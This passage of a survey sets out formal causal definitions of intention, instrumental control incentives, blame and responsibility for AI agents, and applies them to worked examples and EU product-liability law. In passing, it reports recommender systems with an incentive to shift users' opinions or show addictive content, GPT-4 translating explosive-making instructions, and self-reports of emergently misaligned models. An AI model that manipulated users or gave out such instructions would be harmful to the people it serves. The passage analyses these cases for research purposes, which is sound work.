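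Protected attributes are also much harder to vary than an agent's actions. Nobody can assign people a race at birth and see how they do at school. Researchers can put different names on identical job applications, but Kusner and colleagues describe this as an intervention on one aspect of race, such as how employers perceive it. They regard an intervention on race itself as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which may be possible separately but not together. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. A hospital has an easier task, because it can randomise its system's treatments and measure survival under each. It knows what changing the action means, even if it doesn't know the coupling.

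The simplest remedy for unfairness is to predict only from variables that group membership doesn't affect. A university can do this by dropping the test, though its predictions may be less accurate. The hospital can't do the equivalent, because a medical system that avoided affecting anything that matters to the patient's survival couldn't treat anyone.

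## Intention and instrumental goals in causal models

Harm and unfairness concern the effects of an agent's conduct, but people also judge agents by what they were trying to do. A surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a patient does not intend his death, even if the operation kills him. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of intention, including plans for the future. This section concerns the intention with which an agent acts, meaning the effects that are its reasons for acting.

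We find those reasons by supposing that an effect was going to happen anyway and asking whether the agent would still have had reason to act as it did. This is a counterfactual question, so the answer may depend on the coupling.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to causal models and contexts. Suppose it takes action a. It intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to a set S for which some alternative action a′ satisfies

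E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, S = Sₐ)],

and no smaller part of S does the same. The left side is the expected utility of a. On the right, the agent takes a′, but in every context the variables in S keep the values that a would have given them. If the inequality holds, then once the agent has the effects in S, it has no further reason to prefer a. The alternatives come from a reference set that the analyst chooses.

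*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, starting the fire costs him 1, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 9. If the payment came anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he intends to affect the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 0, so destroying the car was not his reason for starting the fire. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also make leaving the garage alone the better choice, but guaranteeing the payment is enough, so the minimality condition excludes the car.

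Lawyers distinguish direct intent from indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues' definition, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, captures only direct intent.

The set S can have several members because agents often act for several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to prison is worth −200. If he has a 10% chance of going to prison, planting the bomb has an expected value of 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, he would still plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were going to die anyway.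 Doing nothing becomes at least as good only when both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends both.

The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent counts as intending, even when nobody disputes the causal model. Suppose a philanthropist, Daniel, can fund five schools and four clinics, two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first programme, for a total of 8. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to affect both schools and clinics, because guaranteeing only the five schools or only the four clinics would still leave doing nothing worth less than 8. But if the reference set also includes the second programme, guaranteeing five schools is enough to make him switch, because the second programme would then give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. The definition then implies that he doesn't intend to fund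 clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore recommend comparing his choice with doing nothing. The harm of an action similarly depends on the default it is compared with.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit, which stops the trolley, but not the death. If the model has only a variable for his death, the death must be what stops the trolley, so the agent intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

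### Guaranteeing it only in some contexts

Bob intended to receive the payment, but the definition so far implies only that he intended to affect whether he received it. To define which outcome an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends to bring about the best value of the variable that it considers possible under its action. Ward and colleagues show that, with this addition, an agent can count as intending an outcome it has no power over.

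Their example is a system that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Users like either comedy or drama and watch only what they like, except that everyone watches addictive content. The system shows everyone addictive content. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which the system can't influence. Suppose 45% of users are awake and like comedy, 45% are awake and like drama, and 10% are asleep. Awake users watch for one hour if they watch at all, and the app plays for eight hours to sleeping users. Eight hours is the best possible outcome, so under the 2018 definition the system intends users to fall asleep with the app on and doesn't intend anyone to watch for an hour.

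Ward and colleagues repair this by guaranteeing an outcome only in selected contexts. They consider policies, which specify an action for everything the agent might observe. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in context e if three conditions hold:

- The outcome's variable belongs to a set S. Each variable in S has its own set of contexts, and e is among the contexts for this variable.
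- Some alternative policy does at least as well as π once we give each variable in S, in its own contexts only, the value that π would give it.
- If we removed any variable from S, or any context from one of the sets, the alternative would no longer do as well.

Average viewing time is 1.7 hours with addictive content and 1.25 hours under an alternative policy of showing everyone comedy. If users who like drama were guaranteed to watch for an hour, the comedy policy would also reach 1.7 hours, so the system intentionally causes these users to watch. Guaranteeing viewing by sleeping users would change nothing, because the app plays for eight hours under both policies. Minimality therefore removes those contexts, and the system does not intend the result that it cannot influence. Comparison with a policy of showing everyone drama likewise shows that the system intends users who like comedy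 to watch. However, showing each user what they like would produce as much viewing time as the addictive content, so viewing time cannot explain why the system chose one over the other.

Because the repaired definition gives verdicts on particular contexts, it is exposed to structural underdetermination even in the simplest models. In the two-treatments case, suppose an AI system gives a treatment solely to keep patients alive, and survival is 80% with it and 50% without it. The system intends to affect survival under every coupling, because if untreated patients had the outcomes that treatment would have given them, 80% would survive too. However, which survivors it intentionally saved depends on the coupling. A patient who would have survived untreated is like the sleeping user, so only survivors who would have died untreated can count as intentionally saved. They make up between 30% and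 50% of all patients, depending on the coupling, and therefore between 37.5% and 62.5% of survivors. When survival is the only outcome in the model, this share of survivors is the probability of necessity for survival.

The share is a ceiling because minimality can exclude some of these survivors. Suppose the treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 20%. Withholding treatment then does as well as treating once we guarantee the survival of 30% of patients. If the model divides the patients whom the treatment saves into one context with probability 30% and another with probability 20%, only the first guarantee is enough by itself, so the system intentionally saves only the patients in the larger context. If we split the larger context into three equal parts that differ in some irrelevant detail, the smaller context and any one of these parts form a minimal set, and the system intentionally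 saves everyone in both groups. As with the weighted harm of Beckers and colleagues, the result depends on how finely the model divides contexts.

### Incentives to control a variable

Before building an agent, a designer may want to know what it would have reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the instrumental control incentive, which formalizes the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues as a means to something else. In its example, a system picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers don't want the system to gain by changing the user's opinions.

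Let D be the agent's decision and X the variable it might control. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes before deciding (written pa), if every optimal policy π* satisfies

E[U with X = X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Both expectations assume that the agent follows π*. The left one is a nested counterfactual, in which X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. In the user's case, it gives the number of times she would click on the posts she actually saw if she held the opinions she would have formed after seeing other posts. Everitt and colleagues do not specify which d to use. Ward and colleagues restate the definition with "there exists" a d, so one decision that makes a difference is enough.

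An agent's incentive to affect a variable X can differ from its intention to do so. An incentive is a property of every optimal policy, whereas an agent can intend something while following a poor policy. The tests also differ. The incentive test keeps the chosen decision but gives X the value it would have under another decision, while the intention test switches to another decision but gives X the value it has under the chosen one.

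### A case that no experiment settles

An agent has two servers, numbered 0 and 1, for storing a file and its backup. A load balancer puts the original on server W, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of what the agent does. The agent chooses whether the backup goes to the same server (D=0) or the other one (D=1), so the backup's server is X = D xor W, where xor gives 0 if its two inputs match and 1 if they differ. The utility is 1 if X differs from W and 0 otherwise, so D=1 is optimal.

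The balancer might follow either Model A or Model B, with D as the action and W as the outcome. E is a fair coin hidden inside the balancer. In Model A, W = E, so the agent's choice doesn't affect where the original goes. In Model B, W = E xor D, so the agent's choice always changes where the original goes. This could happen if the balancer picks a server by checking whether the bits of the request add up to an odd number, and D is one of those bits.

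| Coin E | Decision | Model A: original, backup | Model B: original, backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D=0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | D=1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | D=0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | D=1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In both models, the two copies are together on a random server under D=0 and apart under D=1, with the original equally likely to be on either server. If an engineer forces the original onto a particular server, the backup follows the same rule in both models. If she forces the backup onto one, the original still goes to a random server. Therefore, no experiment on D, W and X can distinguish the models.

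To find what the agent intends, we compare D=1 with D=0. Suppose the coin is 0. In Model A, D=1 would put the backup on server 1. If we keep the backup there and switch to D=0, the original is on server 0, so the copies are apart and the utility is 1. In Model B, D=1 would put the backup on server 0. If we keep it there and switch to D=0, the original is on server 0 too, so the utility is 0. To keep the copies apart in Model B, we must also hold the original on server 1, where D=1 would have put it. Holding only the original does not keep the copies apart in either model, because under D=0 the backup goes wherever the original is. If the coin is 1, the server numbers swap but the utilities are the same.

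| Variables that keep their D=1 values under D=0 | Utility in Model A | Utility in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| W and X | 1 | 1 |

The utility of D=1 is 1, so in Model A the smallest sufficient set is X alone. The agent intends to affect where the backup goes but not where the original goes. In Model B the smallest sufficient set is W and X together, so the agent intends to affect both. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same results, because the guarantees have to cover both values of the coin.

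To check for an instrumental control incentive on X, we keep D=1 and give the backup the server it would have had under D=0. When the coin is 0, that is server 0 in both models. In Model A the original is also on server 0, so the utility falls from 1 to 0 and there is an incentive. In Model B the original is on server 1, so the utility stays at 1 and there is no incentive.

The agent has no incentive to control W in either model, because the backup always avoids the original under D=1. In Model B, the agent therefore intends to affect two variables without an incentive to control either. The definition of the incentive considers one variable at a time. If both variables took their D=0 values, the copies would be together and the utility would fall to 0.

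Let r be the probability that the agent's choice changes where the original goes. It is 0 in Model A, 1 in Model B, and somewhere in between in a range of other models. In the test for the incentive on X, the utility is r. Without control of the backup, the agent would lose 1−r. This loss shrinks gradually as r rises, but the incentive disappears only when r=1. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends to affect W whenever r is above 0. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it has this intention only in the contexts where its choice changes W.

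Model B is also a counterexample to a corollary in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which states that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. In Model B the backup is on server E whatever the agent does, yet the definition implies that the agent intentionally causes it to be there. The proof does not account for what happens when W is held fixed. If the original stays where D=1 put it and the agent switches to D=0, the backup moves to the same server as the original. So the theorem behind the corollary, that an agent's decision is an actual cause of anything the agent intentionally causes, still holds here.

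### When the verdict is safe

The causal diagram alone can sometimes rule out an intention or an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision to the utility that passes through X. Ward and colleagues prove the same for intention. Such a path shows only that the incentive or intention is possible, as Model B illustrates, but without one, both are ruled out under every coupling. Everitt and colleagues use this result to redesign the system that recommends posts. They reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing her opinions then has no effect on the reward, so the system has no incentive to change them.

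When the path exists, experiments may or may not determine the nested counterfactual. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the condition for models with independent noise, meaning that no hidden factor affects two of the observed variables. For an incentive on X, the nested counterfactual is identifiable unless some variable that the decision affects in turn affects the utility both through X and by a path around it. In Model B, W is such a variable, because it determines where the backup goes and also enters the utility directly. To calculate the incentive, we need W's value under D=0 for the first path and its value under D=1 for the second, in the same context. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments do not identify the joint distribution of these two values, which is the coupling again. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses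 the established name for such a variable, a "recanting witness", because its value can differ between paths, like the testimony of a witness who recants.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors give antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if each patient took the painkillers they would have taken without it. We can answer this with experiments because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. We can't answer the same question about antibiotics without further assumptions, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics.

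Bob's fire and the basic model of the user's opinions both pass this test. But if posts also change the user's mood, and her mood affects both her opinions and her clicks, experiments no longer determine how much the system would gain by changing her opinions. This is likely to be common, because a decision often has an early effect that influences many later effects.

Even a safe verdict depends on the assumption of independent noise. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) identifies nested counterfactuals by assuming that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, which is as untestable as a choice of coupling. Verdicts about particular contexts can also be uncertain even when there is no recanting witness. The survival example has none, yet the share of survivors whom the system intentionally saved remains uncertain.

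*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals by restating such questions so that future randomised trials could answer them. For the servers, we can split the agent's choice into two signals, one read by the balancer and one by the backup program, and vary them separately. In both models, the copies end up apart if and only if the backup program receives a 1. An engineer could confirm this by experiment and conclude that the agent's choice works entirely through its instruction to the backup program. In Model B, this conclusion doesn't match the nested counterfactual, under which the agent loses nothing if the backup goes where D=0 would have sent it. The paper proves that the two approaches are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

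The designers of a software agent may also know the order of events. If the balancer stores the original before the agent chooses, the choice can't affect W, and Model B is impossible. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that causal relationships often follow from how designers build an agent and its objective.

### The agent's own model

One could reply that intention depends on what the agent believes, not on which model of the world is true. In a well-known example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Both definitions of intention therefore use the agent's causal model. On this view, an agent that believes Model A intends to affect only the backup, while one that believes Model B intends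 to affect the original too.

The reply is right about what the definitions require, and it identifies a real difference from harm, since an agent's beliefs can't change what happened to the patient. But it assumes that the agent has a view about the coupling. An agent can choose D=1 just by comparing the expected utilities of the two decisions, and each decision has the same expected utility in both models. If the agent represents nothing beyond these utilities, there may be no fact about whether it intends to affect the original.

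Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also has odd results when the agent is unsure which model is correct, because a tiny doubt about the mechanism, or a tiny cost, can change what the agent counts as intending. Suppose the agent gives Model B a probability of 1%. If only the backup keeps its D=1 value, D=0 yields an expected utility of 0.99, just short of 1, so the agent counts as intending to affect the original as well. If choosing D=1 costs the agent 0.01 or more, it counts as intending to affect only the backup.

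An agent's behaviour might reveal which causal model it has. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that an agent that adapts well to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, and that observers can recover this model from how it adapts. Their theorem excludes decisions that work through intermediate variables, so it leaves out instrumental goals. A follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) addresses those decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that agents able to pursue many multi-step goals must have learned to predict the results of their actions, and that one can extract these predictions from their policies.

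This research supports the claim that capable agents have causal models, but this kind of behaviour can't reveal the coupling. An agent that maximises expected utility compares the possible outcomes of each action under the conditions it faces. Interventionally equivalent models assign the same probabilities to those outcomes under every intervention. So an agent that believes Model A and one that believes Model B will adapt in the same way to every change an experimenter can make to the servers, provided they break ties in the same way. For example, if the experimenter forces the backup onto server 1, both agents expect a utility of ½ from either decision.

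With a language model, an experimenter can also ask where the original would have gone under the other decision, and the answer may support one of the causal models. But the answer may not reflect a belief that guides the agent's choices. In a related test, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that such predictions were generally better for more capable models. This makes it more reasonable to ask an agent about its causal model, though predicting responses falls short of showing which counterfactuals the agent relies on when it acts.

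### Tests of intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also define behavioural intention, which requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or utility. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was guaranteed in the relevant contexts, again with a minimal set of variables and contexts. They prove that this matches the subjective definition if the agent acts optimally after every intervention and abandons its original policy when an alternative becomes equally good. Without the second assumption, an agent might keep its policy out of habit even when the outcome was guaranteed, and the test would fail to detect its intention.

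The guarantee is hard to arrange because, to test whether the storage agent intends to affect the backup, an experimenter must put the backup wherever D=1 would have put it. That is the server opposite the coin in Model A and the server matching the coin in Model B. An experimenter who can't see the coin can't do this unless she can rerun the system with the same stored randomness. She could force the backup onto a fixed server, but that is a different intervention.

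The paper's first demonstration uses agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the far right, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many positions. It no longer ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, which Ward and colleagues take as evidence that it had intended to get the coin.

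Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. They take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

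In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so getting him to say "apple" was not its aim. GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered him towards "monkey" and changed its approach once he said it, as one would expect if getting him to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

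A fourth test gave ambiguous evidence. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach him. Under either explanation, the added sentence not only guaranteed that the user knew how to make C-4 but also changed GPT-4's understanding of the text or its priorities.

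These early demonstrations don't test the full definition, because they fix an outcome in every context rather than only in the contexts where the agent intended it. If a user says that an ambulance is coming, the test can't show whether he called it because of GPT-4's advice or would have called one anyway. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an agent intends to affect a variable than of whether it intentionally caused an outcome in a particular case. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice.

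*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines a related question. It scores models on six "intention dimensions", such as harmless versus harmful, by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations. One question asks what the model would prefer when its actions might cause harm as a side effect. The scores are based on self-reports, and the experiments do not guarantee an outcome and then check whether the model behaves differently.

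*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models can tell their own words from words that someone else has inserted into their responses. The experimenters inserted a word into a response by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models typically replied, correctly, that they had not. The experimenters could change this judgement by artificially activating a concept inside the model. The experiment concerns whether a model meant to produce a word, whereas the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues concern the effect an agent wants its action to have.

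## Blame and responsibility

A man drinks several beers, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. He did not intend to hurt anyone, but most people would blame him. Formal definitions of blame therefore depend on more than intention. Some compare the risk under the agent's action with the risk under an alternative, and experiments can measure both risks. Others are based on whether the action caused the outcome that occurred, which can depend on the coupling.

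### Blame as added risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare risks. Let φ be a bad outcome, a the agent's action and a′ an alternative. The added risk is

δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))),

and the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

Here c(a) is the expected cost of action a, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value over all alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death can still be close to 0 because of the cost. The larger N is, the less a given cost reduces blameworthiness.

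An agent has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. In one example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

The drunk driver may have thought an accident unlikely, and a doctor who ignored a drug's printed warnings may have thought the drug safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst replace the agent's own probabilities with those the agent should have had.

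Suppose a hospital's AI system gives a patient treatment 2 in the two-treatments case, and he dies. The risk of death was 0.2 under either treatment and 0.5 without one. No alternative had a lower risk, so the system's blameworthiness for his death is 0 under every coupling. If it had left him untreated, its blameworthiness would have been 0.3, ignoring costs.

Adding an option can change this result. In the model of Richens and colleagues, the patients who die on treatment 2 are the 20% who are allergic to it. Suppose the system could have tested for the allergy and given treatment 1 to those who had it. Only 4% of patients would then have died (20% of 20%), so the system's blameworthiness for giving treatment 2 without a test is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. A trial of the testing policy would measure the 4%, so the blameworthiness still doesn't depend on the coupling.

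The cost term, c(a), is harder to determine from experiments. To calculate it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the cost variables the values they would have under a, leave the agent's actual action in place, and see how much utility falls. This is a nested counterfactual. If costs and everything else the agent cares about contribute to utility additively, c(a) reduces to an average that experiments can measure. Otherwise, it can depend on the coupling between outcomes under different actions. Suppose that rescuing Tom would injure Bob's hand half the time, and that an injured hand matters only if Bob gets a job as a pianist. He has an even chance of getting the job if he goes to an audition, which he would miss if he rescued Tom. The calculation combines the injury from the world where he rescues Tom with the job from the world where he doesn't. The two could coincide in anywhere from none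 to half of the contexts, and no experiment can show how often they do.

### Responsibility for what happened

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure of responsibility based on actual causation. An event that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each of her supporters has a responsibility of 1.

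The definitions of responsibility and blame use the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, which lets the analyst change other variables, as well as hold them fixed, when testing whether one event caused another. The degree of responsibility therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone breaks it. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is ½, because Billy's throw has to be changed before hers makes a difference. If the model also includes whose stone hit, her responsibility is 1, because the analyst can hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit and leave his throw unchanged. It returns to ½ if the analyst rules out any world in which Billy throws and misses.

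An agent's degree of responsibility is defined for a known causal model and context. Chockler and Halpern define its degree of blame as its expected responsibility over the models and contexts that it considered possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

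The measures of responsibility and blame both fail the coin test. If a patient dies after receiving a treatment, the treatment's degree of responsibility for his death is 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B. An agent's degree of blame for giving the treatment is 0 if it believes Model A, ½ if it believes Model B, and ¼ if it considers the models equally likely. Agents with these different beliefs agree about the result of every experiment, so reading experimental results would not make their degrees of blame converge.

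One model of the two-treatments case contains only survival and the choice between treatment 2 and nothing. In this model, the treatment has a responsibility of 1 for the deaths of patients who would have lived without it, and 0 for other deaths. The system's degree of blame before it acts is therefore q, the share of patients whom the treatment kills, which is also the expected harm. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the expected responsibility after the outcome is of interest too. Once the patient has died, it is q/0.2, the probability that the treatment was a but-for cause of his death.

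| Coupling | Blameworthiness | Blame before acting | Probability of but-for causation after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 2 harms nobody (q=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent outcomes (q=0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone who dies would have lived untreated (q=0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the last row, the treatment certainly killed the patient, but the system has no blameworthiness for his death because it chose an option with the lowest available risk. Anyone who builds a system to minimise "blame" has to decide which column they mean.

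If the model records what killed the patient, the degree of blame no longer depends on the coupling, as with actual causation. Treatment 2 then has a responsibility of 1 for every death from an allergic reaction, and the degree of blame is 0.2.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards it as a strength that verdicts about responsibility and blame depend on the model, because people can then argue about which model better describes the world. This defence works only when evidence can favour one model over another.

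### Combining risk and causation

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses both approaches. He assumes that an AI system has control over its actions when its program runs correctly. It is then responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- **Causal condition.** Its action caused the outcome.
- **Epistemic condition.** It believed that some alternative either would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely while being less likely to cause it.

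He uses a bomb with two switches to show that the probability of the outcome takes priority over the probability of causing it. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. The assassin turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, his switch causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, which he thinks is 40% likely. If he had left his switch off, a detonator that works only in that position would have helped set off the bomb whenever the first switch was on, so his inaction would have had a 60% chance of being a cause. The assassin therefore chose the option less likely to cause the explosion, but he is clearly responsible because he raised its probability from 60% to 100%.

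The second half of the epistemic condition deals with marksmen who all have live bullets and all know that the prisoner will die whatever any one of them does. None of them raises the probability of death, so nobody would be responsible under a purely risk-based condition. Beckers finds this unacceptable because each marksman could, by not shooting, have lowered the probability that he was a cause of the death.

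Beckers uses his own definition of causation, CNESS, for the causal condition. Roughly, a cause must either be a necessary part of a set of events sufficient for the effect or lead to the effect through a chain of such steps, and there must be an alternative to it that would not produce the effect along the same path or part of it. In a model with only an action and an outcome, CNESS agrees with the but-for test, so the treatment caused the patient's death in Model B but not in Model A.

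However, the coin example does not show that the full definition of responsibility gives different verdicts in the two models. The system is not responsible in Model A because it didn't cause the death, or in Model B because both actions were equally risky and equally likely to cause a death. A drug that cuts survival from 60% to 50% is a better example. A system that knows this and gives the drug meets the epistemic condition, so whether it is responsible for a particular death depends on whether the drug caused it. Given these survival rates, the probability that it did could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

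The risk comparison in the epistemic condition uses only interventional probabilities. It is harder to tell whether the comparison of causal probabilities does too. In a model with only an action and an outcome, the probability that an action causes the outcome equals the outcome's probability under that action minus the probability that the outcome would occur whichever action was taken. Two actions with the same risk are therefore equally likely to cause the outcome, so the second half of the condition never applies.

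The epistemic condition can apply once the model records what killed the patient. Suppose again that treatment 2 has no effect on the disease in the patients it kills. As in the harm analysis of Beckers and colleagues, the probability of causing death is 0.2 for treatment 2 and 0.2 − s for treatment 1. Here s is the share of patients who would die on either treatment, which a survival trial cannot determine. Both treatments have the same risk of death, so a system that gives treatment 2 meets the epistemic condition if it believes that s is above 0, but not if it believes that s is 0.

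Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the outcome's probability to the increase in the probability of causing it, with the latter multiplied by a weight α that the analyst chooses. For a death after treatment 2, the degree is αs, or 0.04α if the two treatments' effects are independent. A small change in survival rates can eliminate the second term. If treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients and treatment 1 saved 80%, no alternative would be as safe as treatment 2, and the system's responsibility would be zero.

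### How courts proceed without the answer

Many civil courts require a claimant to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the damage. In the patient's case, the survival rates allow any probability of but-for causation from 0 to 1. Under independence it is exactly 0.5, which just misses the standard. The doubled-risk rule doesn't help the family, because treatment 2 lowered the risk of death. A family with only survival rates as evidence would lose because the claimant bears the burden of proof, even though the court had not found that the patient would have died anyway.

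A presumption of causation can shift that uncertainty to the defendant. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) that national courts may rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions to establish that a vaccine caused an injury, even without scientific consensus.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, goes further. It counts software as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume the link in two situations:

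- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

The defendant may rebut either presumption. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made that date one day earlier. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so.

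Under the directive, the defect must have caused the damage, so the comparison is with what would have happened if the product had lacked the defect, rather than if nobody had been treated. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. If the hospital's system gave treatment 2 because its makers had properly designed it to, the family might have no claim, even if the treatment killed the patient.

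Suppose instead that the patient's chart recorded his allergy and a software fault made the system ignore it. A fatal allergic reaction is a typical result of such a fault, so the court would presume that the fault caused his death. The manufacturer might reply that the patient would also have died on treatment 1. Allergic patients always die on treatment 2, so the probability that he would have lived without the fault is the survival rate of allergic patients on treatment 1. A trial can measure this rate, which is 80% in the model of Richens and colleagues. When the outcome is uncertain under both options, a trial may not settle whether the patient would have lived, and that uncertainty then counts against the manufacturer rather than the family.

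Claims outside the directive depend largely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Italy has since adopted a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by AI systems, in force since 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

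### Several agents acting in turn

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the revised directive lets a claimant hold them jointly and severally liable, so any one of them can be made to pay the full amount. The claimant can therefore be compensated before anyone works out how much each company contributed. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat, however, need to know which agent's actions contributed to the damage.

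Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for agents that act over a series of steps and each observe only part of their environment. The decision process specifies the probability of each next state. To ask what would have happened had one agent acted differently, they turn the process into a structural causal model with independent noise at every step. They acknowledge that the process does not determine which causal model to use, and that the choice can significantly affect claims about causation.

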